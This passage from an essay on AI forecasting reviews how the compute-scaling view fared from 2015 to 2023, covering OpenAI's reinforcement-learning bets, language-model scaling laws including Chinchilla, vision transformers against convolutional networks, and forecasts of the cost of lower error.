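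In 2020 a laboratory could have used its compute to train systems to predict text or to do reinforcement learning over long tasks, and the report did not rank one above the other. The choice was partly implicit in the model's horizon, the time a system waits for feedback on each example. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, while a system that learns from the results of a year-long project has to wait a year. Going from a second to a year multiplies the compute needed by about 30 million, an increase that takes 13 years at the growth rate Cotra assumed and seven at the rate Crox reports. A forecaster therefore had to guess which kind of training would work before the model could give a date.

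## Language models against learning from scratch: the bets of 2015 to 2022

By 2016 several AI laboratories agreed that growing compute would drive progress but disagreed about what a system should learn from. One option was *learning from scratch*, in which an agent begins with no knowledge and relies entirely on reinforcement learning, and another was predicting text. Both could use almost any amount of compute, so this period tests whether the compute-scaling view can predict which of two scalable methods will win. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, left the clearest record because it tried both.

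### OpenAI's bets

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a software platform that let a program use a computer as a person does, by reading the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It launched with a thousand environments, including Flash games, browser tasks and the commercial game GTA V. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in earlier environments to master new ones quickly, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence". OpenAI modeled Universe on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs on which the best error rate had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016) announced the release for OpenAI and suggested that the strategic contest in AI was now about environments and computation rather than static datasets.

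A small agent learned the video game Pong in an hour and played it far better than people could at that speed. Browser tasks were harder. Copying human demonstrations worked, but reinforcement learning often failed to find any reward because random clicking rarely completes a task with many steps. If a task takes ten correct clicks in a row and the screen offers 20 places to click, random clicking succeeds about once in 10 trillion attempts. Each additional click requires 20 times as many attempts, so ten times as much compute isn't enough to add even one.

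The project never produced a general agent. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser tasks, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that it came "way too early". Developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, which start with a rough knowledge of what a web page is for. OpenAI's goal later proved reachable, but learning from scratch made it nearly impossible.

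Its next bet was on a training method. In March 2017, Salimans, Ho and colleagues published *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their program makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to each, and lets every copy attempt the task. It then moves the original network toward the noise that earned high rewards:

θ_new = θ + α/(nσ) · Σ F_i ε_i

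Here θ is the network's adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, n is the number of copies, ε_i is the noise added to copy i, F_i is that copy's reward, σ is the size of the noise and α is the size of the step. The machines can recreate one another's noise, so each has to send the others only its reward. With 1,440 processor cores, this method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes, while a standard method took about ten hours on 32 cores.

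Evolution strategies could be split across many machines with almost no loss of speed, but they could still use compute inefficiently. The usual method, backpropagation, calculates exactly how each parameter affects the error. OpenAI reported that evolution strategies could be 1,000 times slower than backpropagation at recognizing handwritten digits, a simple task where this calculation is possible, as it is in predicting text. OpenAI did not use evolution strategies for its later large systems.

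OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, was a much bigger success. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, and neither can see the whole map. The program learned by playing against itself for ten months. It lost two exhibition matches in August 2018, then beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and won more than 99% of its public games that month. OpenAI had restricted the game to 17 of its more than 100 characters, and people had tuned the intermediate rewards by hand. Self-play still reached the intended level, but the resulting program could only play Dota.

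OpenAI used the same training code for a robot hand, which learned to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019. The hand learned entirely in simulation, where the program kept varying friction, weights and sizes so that the real world would seem like one more variation. A conventional algorithm solved the cube, and the network learned only to carry out the moves. The hand completed 60% of moderately difficult scrambles and 20% of the hardest. OpenAI later closed the robotics team, and its former head, Wojciech Zaremba, blamed a lack of data. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that language and vision models have since brought robotics to an inflection point.

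The GPT models began as a smaller project. GPT-1, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters. Its developers trained it to predict the text of novels, then trained it further on labeled examples for each task. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It could attempt tasks without further training, though often badly. GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

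Researchers often measure training compute in *petaflop/s-days* (8.64 × 10^19 operations each). OpenAI Five took about 770 and GPT-3 about 3,640. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, and another estimate puts the ratio at two. By either estimate, DeepMind had used at least half of GPT-3's compute on a program that could only play Go, and a forecaster could not have predicted from compute alone how different the results would be.

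### What believers in compute disagreed about

Sutton's essay appeared in March 2019, a month after GPT-2 and a month before OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions. Sutton likens self-play to search because both can use massive computation. He also praises learning from huge training sets in speech recognition, but he never mentions models pretrained on text. Anyone who used the essay that spring to choose between the two OpenAI projects would more likely have picked Dota than GPT-2.

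The essayist Gwern Branwen described a similar split between laboratories in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He thought DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by inventing the parts of a brain one by one and scaling each up, while OpenAI was betting that a simple network, trained on enough varied data, would develop most of those parts by itself. DeepMind had more money and staff, and both laboratories believed in compute, so Gwern attributed the difference to conviction.

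Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had written down the broader belief in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he recalls arguing that clever new methods matter little and listing seven things that do matter: compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of that data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation stable.

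Amodei says the memo wasn't specifically about language models, and that text prediction and reinforcement learning both offered suitable objectives. He dates it to 2017 but also to just after GPT-1, which came out in 2018. He recalls being about 50% confident in 2019. In Patel's earlier interview with him, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he says he had seen the same regular gains in speech recognition, Dota and robotics, and that GPT-1 convinced him about language. As late as 2020 he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making language models larger. In the memo, he rightly expected scale to work, but he did not rank text above games.

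### Forecasts from measured curves

The first large set of measurements came from Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to study translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on subsets of each dataset, roughly doubling the data each time, and looked for the best model size at every step. Error followed a power law in the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most theory had predicted 0.5 or 1.

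Their second finding was that better network designs lowered the error curve but did not seem to change its exponent. If two methods have the same exponent, the crossover formula divides by zero, and the method that starts behind never catches up. A ranking of similar designs from small experiments should therefore hold at large scale. In translation the exponent was 0.128, so a design that cuts error by 10% helps as much as 2.3 times the data. Halving the error with data alone would take about 225 times the data.

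Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, brought the same approach to transformers at OpenAI. They varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When nothing else was holding the model back, they found

loss ∝ N^(−0.076), loss ∝ D^(−0.095), loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered: one design could be 40 times wider relative to its depth than another and perform almost equally well. Kaplan and colleagues forecast that larger models would keep improving and would learn more from each token. GPT-3 came out four months later, more than 100 times larger than their largest model, and its loss stayed close to the predicted trend.

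This forecast of a measurable quantity was right, but it did not cover what the model would be able to do. Amodei told Patel that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while it is very hard to predict when a specific ability, such as arithmetic, will appear. A model's chance of giving the right sum may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, a huge improvement that hardly changes its score on a test that counts correct answers.

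GPT-3's results surprised Gwern too. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, but thought the gains might be fading by then. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written shortly after GPT-3 appeared, makes several forecasts. One extends OpenAI's curve by another factor of 1,000 in compute, which would lower the loss from 1.73 to about 1.24. The largest training runs have since passed that amount of compute, but companies have not published losses comparable with his figure.

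He also expected models to solve many benchmarks, including the common-sense test WinoGrande, before they reached 10 trillion parameters. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, whose size it did not disclose, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. People score about 94%.

He had identified the method better than almost anyone, but he underestimated how quickly its success would persuade other laboratories. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and in October 2020 he noted that no other comparable model had passed 17 billion parameters. By April 2022, AI21 Labs had built a model with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind one with 280 billion, Microsoft and Nvidia one with 530 billion, and Google one with 540 billion.

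### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Most of the language models Hestness and colleagues studied were *LSTMs*, recurrent networks that carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text as they process it. If OpenAI had scaled up LSTMs instead of transformers, its bet on text might have taken much longer to succeed.

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers. On the first few dozen tokens of a passage, a large LSTM predicted about as well as a transformer. After about 100 tokens, the LSTM stopped benefiting from additional context, while the transformer kept improving through all 1,024. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, whereas an LSTM has to compress everything it may need into its summary. When they plotted loss against model size, the gap between the curves widened as the models grew, so switching to a transformer saved more compute at larger scales.

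The transformer's widening lead over the LSTM is an exception to the rule that better designs don't change the exponent. Amodei told Patel that an LSTM would have had a different slope. Gwern disagreed. He thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, because the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. In terms of the crossover formula, Gwern thinks the transformer has a lower starting error, while Amodei thinks it has a larger exponent. The widening lead supports Amodei's view, at least for long passages.

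Transformers also suit the available hardware better than LSTMs do. Graphics chips are fast because they perform thousands of multiplications at once. During training, an LSTM must process a passage one word at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle, while a transformer can process all the words together. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in June 2017 and reported better English–German translations than the best earlier combination of models, using less than a third of the training compute. A forecaster therefore had good evidence for transformers within months. OpenAI used one for GPT-1 a year after the paper, though OpenAI Five was still an LSTM in 2019.

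In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the existing chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the central ideas by the end of the 1980s but waited about two decades for suitable hardware, which arrived because companies had built graphics chips for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another group did similar work with a few graphics chips.

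Her argument weakens any forecast that treats compute as a single quantity. A falling price per operation helps only the methods whose operations the new chips do well. The winning method's advantage over its rivals can also grow, because chip designers then optimize for it. Her thesis is hard to test, since nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done on chips made for them, but recurrent networks offer some evidence. Researchers later found versions that a graphics chip can train in parallel, and developers have combined them with standard transformer layers in large models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

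### How to divide compute between model size and data

A laboratory that has chosen transformers and text still has to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less data.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) to enlarge the model, with model size (N) growing as C^0.73 and data (D) as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks odd at first, since loss falls faster with data than with size. But for the same reason, data has to grow less than size to reduce loss by the same amount. This reasoning alone would have N growing as C^0.57.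 Kaplan and colleagues also found that it was most efficient to train very large models and stop early, which raised the exponent to 0.73.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas conflicted. At about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than three times what GPT-3 used, the recommended amount of data would become too small to reach the predicted loss. They expected the laws to break down by that point, though they thought the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Developers still followed the recommendation. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, trained on about the same number of tokens.

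Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reexamined the question at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a law with two variables:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is for too little data. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues had already argued for predicting error from model size and data together.

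Minimizing the loss for a fixed budget C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β))

As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent of the last expression is close to zero and the best ratio of data to model size hardly changes with compute. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger.

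Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, for about the same compute. It beat Gopher on most tests. They attributed the earlier mistake to the schedule on which a program shrinks its adjustments during training. The shrinking should finish when the data run out, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have, which made training a smaller model on more data seem less worthwhile. Porian and colleagues (2024) later attributed the mistake to other details of the small experiments instead, including the failure to count the compute used by the network's last layer.

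The constants in the law are less certain than the recommendation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data and fitted the same formula again. The losses below follow from the two sets of constants:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.993 | 2.000 |
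| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Infinitely large model | no limit | 300 billion | 1.941 | 1.949 |

Both versions of the formula put Chinchilla ahead of Gopher. But the original constants imply that no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large, while with the refitted constants a large enough model could. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate in compute.

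The constant E, which sets a floor on the loss, makes a large difference to long-range forecasts. Under Gwern's curve, which has no floor, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 28%. Under the two-variable law, the same increase lowers it by only 6 to 9%, starting from a model that divides GPT-3's compute optimally between parameters and data. This smaller reduction could still bring a large gain in ability. Gwern argued that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable because they depend on reasoning rather than on spelling and grammar.

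For two years before the correction, developers built very large models based on a mistaken extrapolation. Scaling laws had supported the right method but led developers to use too little training data per parameter. Developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to users. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter.

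### The sceptics and the 2021 forecasting contest

Few critics of language models attached a date or a number to their doubts, but some made claims specific enough to check. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains this. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would fail. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

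In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling might already be reaching diminishing returns, and that the measures that improved with scale did not capture real comprehension. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was then about 60%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% a year later. Marcus was wrong that deep learning was hitting a wall, at least for that year, but GPT-4 still invented facts, a problem he had criticized in earlier models.

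The most quantitative doubt about scaling came from Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced MATH, a set of competition math problems, in March 2021. The best model solved 6.9% of them, and accuracy rose very slowly with model size. They calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to solve 40%. They concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale.

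That August, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, whose group had helped to create the dataset, announced the results of a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four tests up to 2025. Their forecasts for June 30, 2022 fared as follows:

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

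The results on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals, even though Steinhardt had found their MATH forecasts surprisingly high. The contest's website limited how wide an interval forecasters could enter, and the prizes were small, but a separate team of well-paid forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred.

Chinchilla set the winning score on MMLU, so correcting the balance between size and data contributed to the surprise. The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, published on the day of the deadline. Google started from its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, which solved only 8.8% of the problems despite being three times the size of GPT-3. Further training on mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%, and generating many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore largely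 right that size alone would not be enough. The forecasters underestimated how soon somebody would find the other improvements.

Steinhardt then entered his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. He had written down his reasons in advance, and correctly expected larger models to produce most of the gain on MMLU. He ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament and then that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). He ranked the original contest's forecasters last, and their MMLU forecasts had again been far too low.

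Steinhardt also found a mistake in his own reasoning. He had estimated the gains from larger models while holding the amount of training data constant, although Hoffmann and colleagues had shown four months earlier that it should grow in proportion to model size.

The original contest's longest-range forecast was the least accurate. In 2021, its forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by June 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 97.3% on a 500-question sample of the test, using a language model it had further trained with reinforcement learning.

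## Image recognition: built-in structure and the cost of lower error

Images offer a cleaner test than text of the claim that methods with less built-in knowledge win as data grows. Convolution, which Sutton still approved of in *The Bitter Lesson*, builds in a specific assumption about pictures that designers can keep or drop. Since 2020, they have tried both at very large scale.

### What convolution assumes and what a transformer has to learn

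A convolutional layer applies one small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels matter most to each other and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. It also greatly reduces the number of weights to learn. For a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels, a layer connecting every pixel to every output position would have about 2.5 billion weights, while a single 3 by 3 filter has nine.

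In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues dropped most of this structure. Their *vision transformer* cuts the image into 196 square patches and feeds them to a standard transformer as if they were words. Each patch can draw information from every other patch, in proportions that the network learns. Each patch also gets a position code, a list of numbers that at first contains no information about the layout of the image. During training, neighboring patches developed similar codes, as did patches in the same row or column. Parts of the early layers learned to draw information only from nearby patches, much as a convolution does, while other parts drew it from most of the image.

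The researchers also tried giving the model position codes for each patch's row and column, but this worked no better than numbering the patches in order and letting the model learn the two-dimensional layout. On a test with only five labeled examples per category, the model scored 64.0% with row and column codes, 64.2% with numbered patches, and 61.4% with no position codes.

### Small image sets and large ones

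The main experiment pretrained transformers of three sizes on three sets of labeled images and then tested them on ImageNet:

| Images used for pretraining | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters | 632 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | not tested |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

On the smallest set, the transformers scored a few points below ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, of similar size, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. On the largest set, the order reversed. With some extra refinements, the best transformer reached 88.55% accuracy, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet that was pretrained on the same images using about four times as much compute. When trained on random subsets of the largest set, a small transformer did much worse than a comparable ResNet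 with 9 million images and better with 90 million.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" (inductive bias means built-in assumptions). They also tested a hybrid that passed the image through a convolutional network first. The hybrid did better than the plain transformer at small compute budgets, but both scored 87.12% at the largest budget tested.

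Many researchers took these results to mean that transformers scale better, but the published figures don't clearly show that. Averaged over five tests, the transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for the same accuracy, which is a lead at a given scale and not a faster rate of improvement. Fitting a power law to the ImageNet errors of the seven ResNets and six transformers gives

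ResNets: error ∝ C^(−0.129)

transformers: error ∝ C^(−0.108)

The ResNets were behind but improving slightly faster. Extrapolated, the two curves meet at about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the largest run in the study, at an error of about 9.5%. But leaving out the smallest ResNet moves the meeting point to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have doubted that convolutional networks would stay behind, but without being able to predict when they would catch up.

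### Convolution with equal compute

Three years later, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, ran the missing comparison at Google DeepMind. They argued that earlier studies had mostly set transformers against old ResNets, and that nobody had given a convolutional network as much compute as the best transformers. They took NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, left it unchanged, and pretrained it on about 4 billion labeled images. They measured compute in hours on one core of Google's TPU v4 chip and estimated how long the published transformers would have taken on the same hardware:

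| Model | Type | Pretraining, core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With a change to the final stage of training, the NFNet reached 90.4%. Its loss fell along a power law as compute grew, with no sign of the plateau that Sutton expects from methods with built-in knowledge. The comparison covers only one test, and it's imperfect because the NFNet was tuned for this chip and the transformers had learned from a slightly smaller image set. Still, the NFNet and the transformers performed almost equally well despite their very different designs.

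Meanwhile, some designers had brought structure back into transformers. Swin, a popular variant from 2021, processes an image in stages from fine to coarse, as convolutional networks do. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernized a plain convolutional network and found that it could compete with Swin on several tests.

Most leading vision systems now use transformers. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a vision transformer with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. SAM 3, Meta's November 2025 system for finding and outlining objects, also uses a vision transformer, as does Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model from January 2026 that accepts images. Convolution remains common where compute is scarce, and Meta trained small convolutional networks to imitate DINOv3.

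The design that Sutton's principle favored did become standard, but probably not for the reason he gave. More data removed the transformer's disadvantage but didn't make it clearly more accurate. Smith and colleagues say their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That supports investing in compute, but it doesn't help with choosing a design. They suggest that a more practical reason to prefer transformers is that the same components can handle text and images.

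A simulation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain why convolution held up. The simulated data depended on 10 of 1,000 possible factors. A model given only those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a set accuracy. A model given all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations, or 175 if it was penalized for using too many factors. But a model given nine correct factors and one wrong one learned quickly and then stopped improving, and the penalized model overtook it. Built-in knowledge causes a plateau when it leaves out something that matters. Convolution leaves out little in ordinary photographs, since a stack of filters can eventually combine information from the whole image.

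### Twenty years of vision papers

The rise of the vision transformer also shows that a method can become popular without being more accurate at equal compute. This is a problem for the one study that has tried to test Sutton's principles across a whole field. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, sampled 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. Three language models read each title and abstract and gave it 0 to 10 points on each of five principles:

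- learning over hand engineering
- search over rules of thumb
- ability to improve with more compute
- generality over specialization
- reliance on mathematical principles over imitation of the brain

Yousefi and Collins added up the points and, for each year separately, compared the total with the logarithm of the paper's citations.

Scores for learning and for use of compute rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not. The total score was most strongly linked to citations in 2015, when each extra point was associated with about 15% more citations and the total explained 17% of the variation. The total explained less than 5% in 12 of the 20 years, and almost nothing in 2021. When the principles were analyzed separately, papers that scored higher on search had fewer citations in every year from 2016 to 2021, although Sutton ranks search alongside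 learning. Yousefi and Collins advise caution about interpreting any one score because the five overlap a lot.

The ratings are open to doubt. No human expert checked them, and the three models hardly agreed on the fifth principle. The instructions listed deep learning as an example of generality, and they listed gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as an example of search. A high total may therefore mean little more than that a paper used neural networks. The models also date from 2024 and had learned from text written after most of the contests were over.

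Even with perfect ratings, citations would be weak evidence that a method won. Researchers cite datasets, surveys and the baselines they hope to beat, and a fashionable topic attracts more authors, who then cite one another. The highest correlations come from the years when convolutional networks were spreading through the field, so high citation counts then went to a method with a lot of built-in structure. Citations for the 2024 papers were counted only about a month after the conference. A better test would rate methods when they first appear and check years later which ones lead at equal compute.

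### A forecast that lower error would become unaffordable

Thompson and colleagues also made a forecast that challenges the compute-scaling view from another side. They accepted that deep learning improves with compute but argued that the price of further improvement would soon be too high. Neil Thompson had led the study of compute in chess and Go, and the method was similar. The team went through 1,058 papers and plotted error against compute. For ImageNet, where about 60 models came with usable figures, they found

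compute ∝ (1/error)^9, or error ∝ C^(−0.11)

Halving the error therefore takes 2^9, or about 500, times the compute. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to about 130 to 15,000 times the compute. In theory the exponent should be at least 4. Cutting the error by a factor of k takes at least k² times the data, and because these networks have to grow with the data, compute grows as the square of the data, or at least k⁴.

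Thompson and colleagues extended the curve to lower errors and converted the compute into money. In 2022 they repeated the exercise with newer results:

| Target | Compute, 2020 version | Cost, 2020 version | Compute, 2022 version | Cost, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% error | 10^28 FLOP | $100 billion | 10^26 FLOP | $1 billion |
| ImageNet, 1% error | 10^37 FLOP | $10^20 | 10^33 FLOP | $10^16 |
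| Object detection (COCO), 30% error | 10^32 FLOP | $10^15 | 10^23 FLOP | $1 million |

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021) noted that the trend in error would reach 5% by 2025, but argued from the $100 billion price that the trend could not continue as it was. Researchers would have to find more efficient methods or accept much slower progress. Without a breakthrough, the paper said, the field would probably return to relying more on experts to identify what a system needs to learn.

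Within days, Gwern objected in the forum discussion *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that the team had collected scattered results from the literature and ignored controlled experiments that scale up a single design. Thompson and colleagues answered in the 2022 version that such experiments can mislead too, because a steep curve may only show that a design's small versions are bad. If its published curve had held, NASNet, a network from 2017, would have reached an error of 6.85% with the compute of one of the largest vision models, more than two points below the actual record. They took the absence of any such result as a sign that the curve doesn't hold at that scale.

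The 2020 cost projections were much higher than the ninth-power law implies. Under that law, cutting the error from 11.5%, the record at the time, to 5% would take about 1,800 times the compute, but the projections have it taking 100,000 times. The larger figure fits a steeper law, with a power of about 14, that the team got by estimating compute from the hardware used. With the ninth power, the projected cost would have been nearer $2 billion than $100 billion. The projections also left out the team's own estimate that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. Over five years, that alone would have cut the $100 billion to about $2 billion.

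### What better algorithms did to the price

The first large reduction in compute came within three months. The 2020 record holder, Noisy Student, took 12,300 core-days on Google's TPU v3 chips to reach 88.4% accuracy. The vision transformer of October 2020 reached 88.55% with 2,500. The NFNet of 2023 lowered the error from Noisy Student's 11.6% to 9.6%. Under the ninth-power law, that should have taken more than five times Noisy Student's compute, but it took about a quarter less, if a TPU v4 core does twice the work of a v3 core. Some of the reduction came from data, because Noisy Student used Google's large image collection without its labels and the later models had the labels.

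Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published ImageNet results to estimate how much algorithms contributed to progress, building on an earlier dataset of Thompson's. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, data and the year, then changed these three one at a time, in every order, and averaged the gains from each. From AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, to the largest vision transformer of 2020, algorithms and compute each accounted for about 44% of the improvement and data for 12%. They estimated that every nine months, better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given accuracy.

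At that rate, five years of progress would cut the $100 billion to about $1 billion. But the 95% interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, so the cost could be anywhere from $3 million to $19 billion. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) had measured the compute needed to match AlexNet and found that it halved every 16 months, the slower rate that Cotra started from. Erdil and Besiroglu show that such figures can vary about tenfold depending on the target accuracy, and that easier targets give slower rates.

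The 2022 revision lowered the projected costs by a factor of a hundred for ImageNet and a billion for object detection. New data and changes in the fit account for part of the drop, so it doesn't measure progress in algorithms alone. The fitted power for ImageNet rose from 9 to about 12. Accounting for the passage of time raised it further, to 15.5, because the fit no longer attributed gains from better algorithms to compute.

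The 5% target was never properly tested. The record error was 9.0% in 2022, and laboratories then turned mostly to broader tests. Some of the remaining error also comes from wrong labels in ImageNet. The best vision transformer of 2020 had an error of 11.45% on the original labels but 9.28% on a corrected set. A power law that falls toward zero does not account for this error, which more compute can reduce only if the model learns the same labeling mistakes.

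Thompson and colleagues were right that nobody would reach much lower error by enlarging the methods of 2020. They were wrong about how soon cost would become a serious constraint. They also thought a return to expert knowledge was likely, which has not happened, and they underestimated how much computation companies would pay for. xAI trained Grok 4 with about five times the 10^26 FLOP that they called prohibitive in the 2022 version of their paper, though Grok 4 is a general language model, which has far more paying customers than an image classifier.

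## Choosing methods for large training runs from small ones

AI laboratories now routinely forecast which methods will win. A large training run costs too much to repeat with every promising dataset, network design or training rule, so developers test the candidates in small runs and use the results to choose one for the large run. Several research groups have measured how often these forecasts, made before the large run, are right.

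### The procedure

A careful version has six steps:

1. Developers set the budget of the large run and choose a measure for comparing candidates, usually the pretraining loss.
2. They pick several small model sizes and increase the training data in proportion to size, so that the small runs resemble the large one.
3. For each candidate and size, they tune the *hyperparameters*, settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters.
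4. They train every model to the end of its schedule before comparing losses.
5. They fit a curve of loss against compute to the smaller runs and check whether it predicts the largest of them.
6. They extend each candidate's curve to the full budget and choose the one with the lowest predicted loss.

Many developers take a shortcut. They train all the candidates at one small size and assume that the order will stay the same.

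The shortcut fails when the curves cross between the small size and the large one, as in the crossover formula. Developers often describe a new method's advantage as a *speedup*, which is the compute or data the old method would need to reach the new method's loss, divided by what the new method used. The order never changes if the speedup is 1.4 at every scale, but if it falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grow, it may drop below 1 at larger sizes and reverse the order. A comparison at a single size can't distinguish these cases.

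Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found such reversals among the designs of their time. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs at Google, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had put together from transformer and convolution parts. SuperGLUE, in the last two columns, is a test of language understanding:

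| Size | Loss, standard transformer | Loss, Evolved Transformer | SuperGLUE, standard | SuperGLUE, Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

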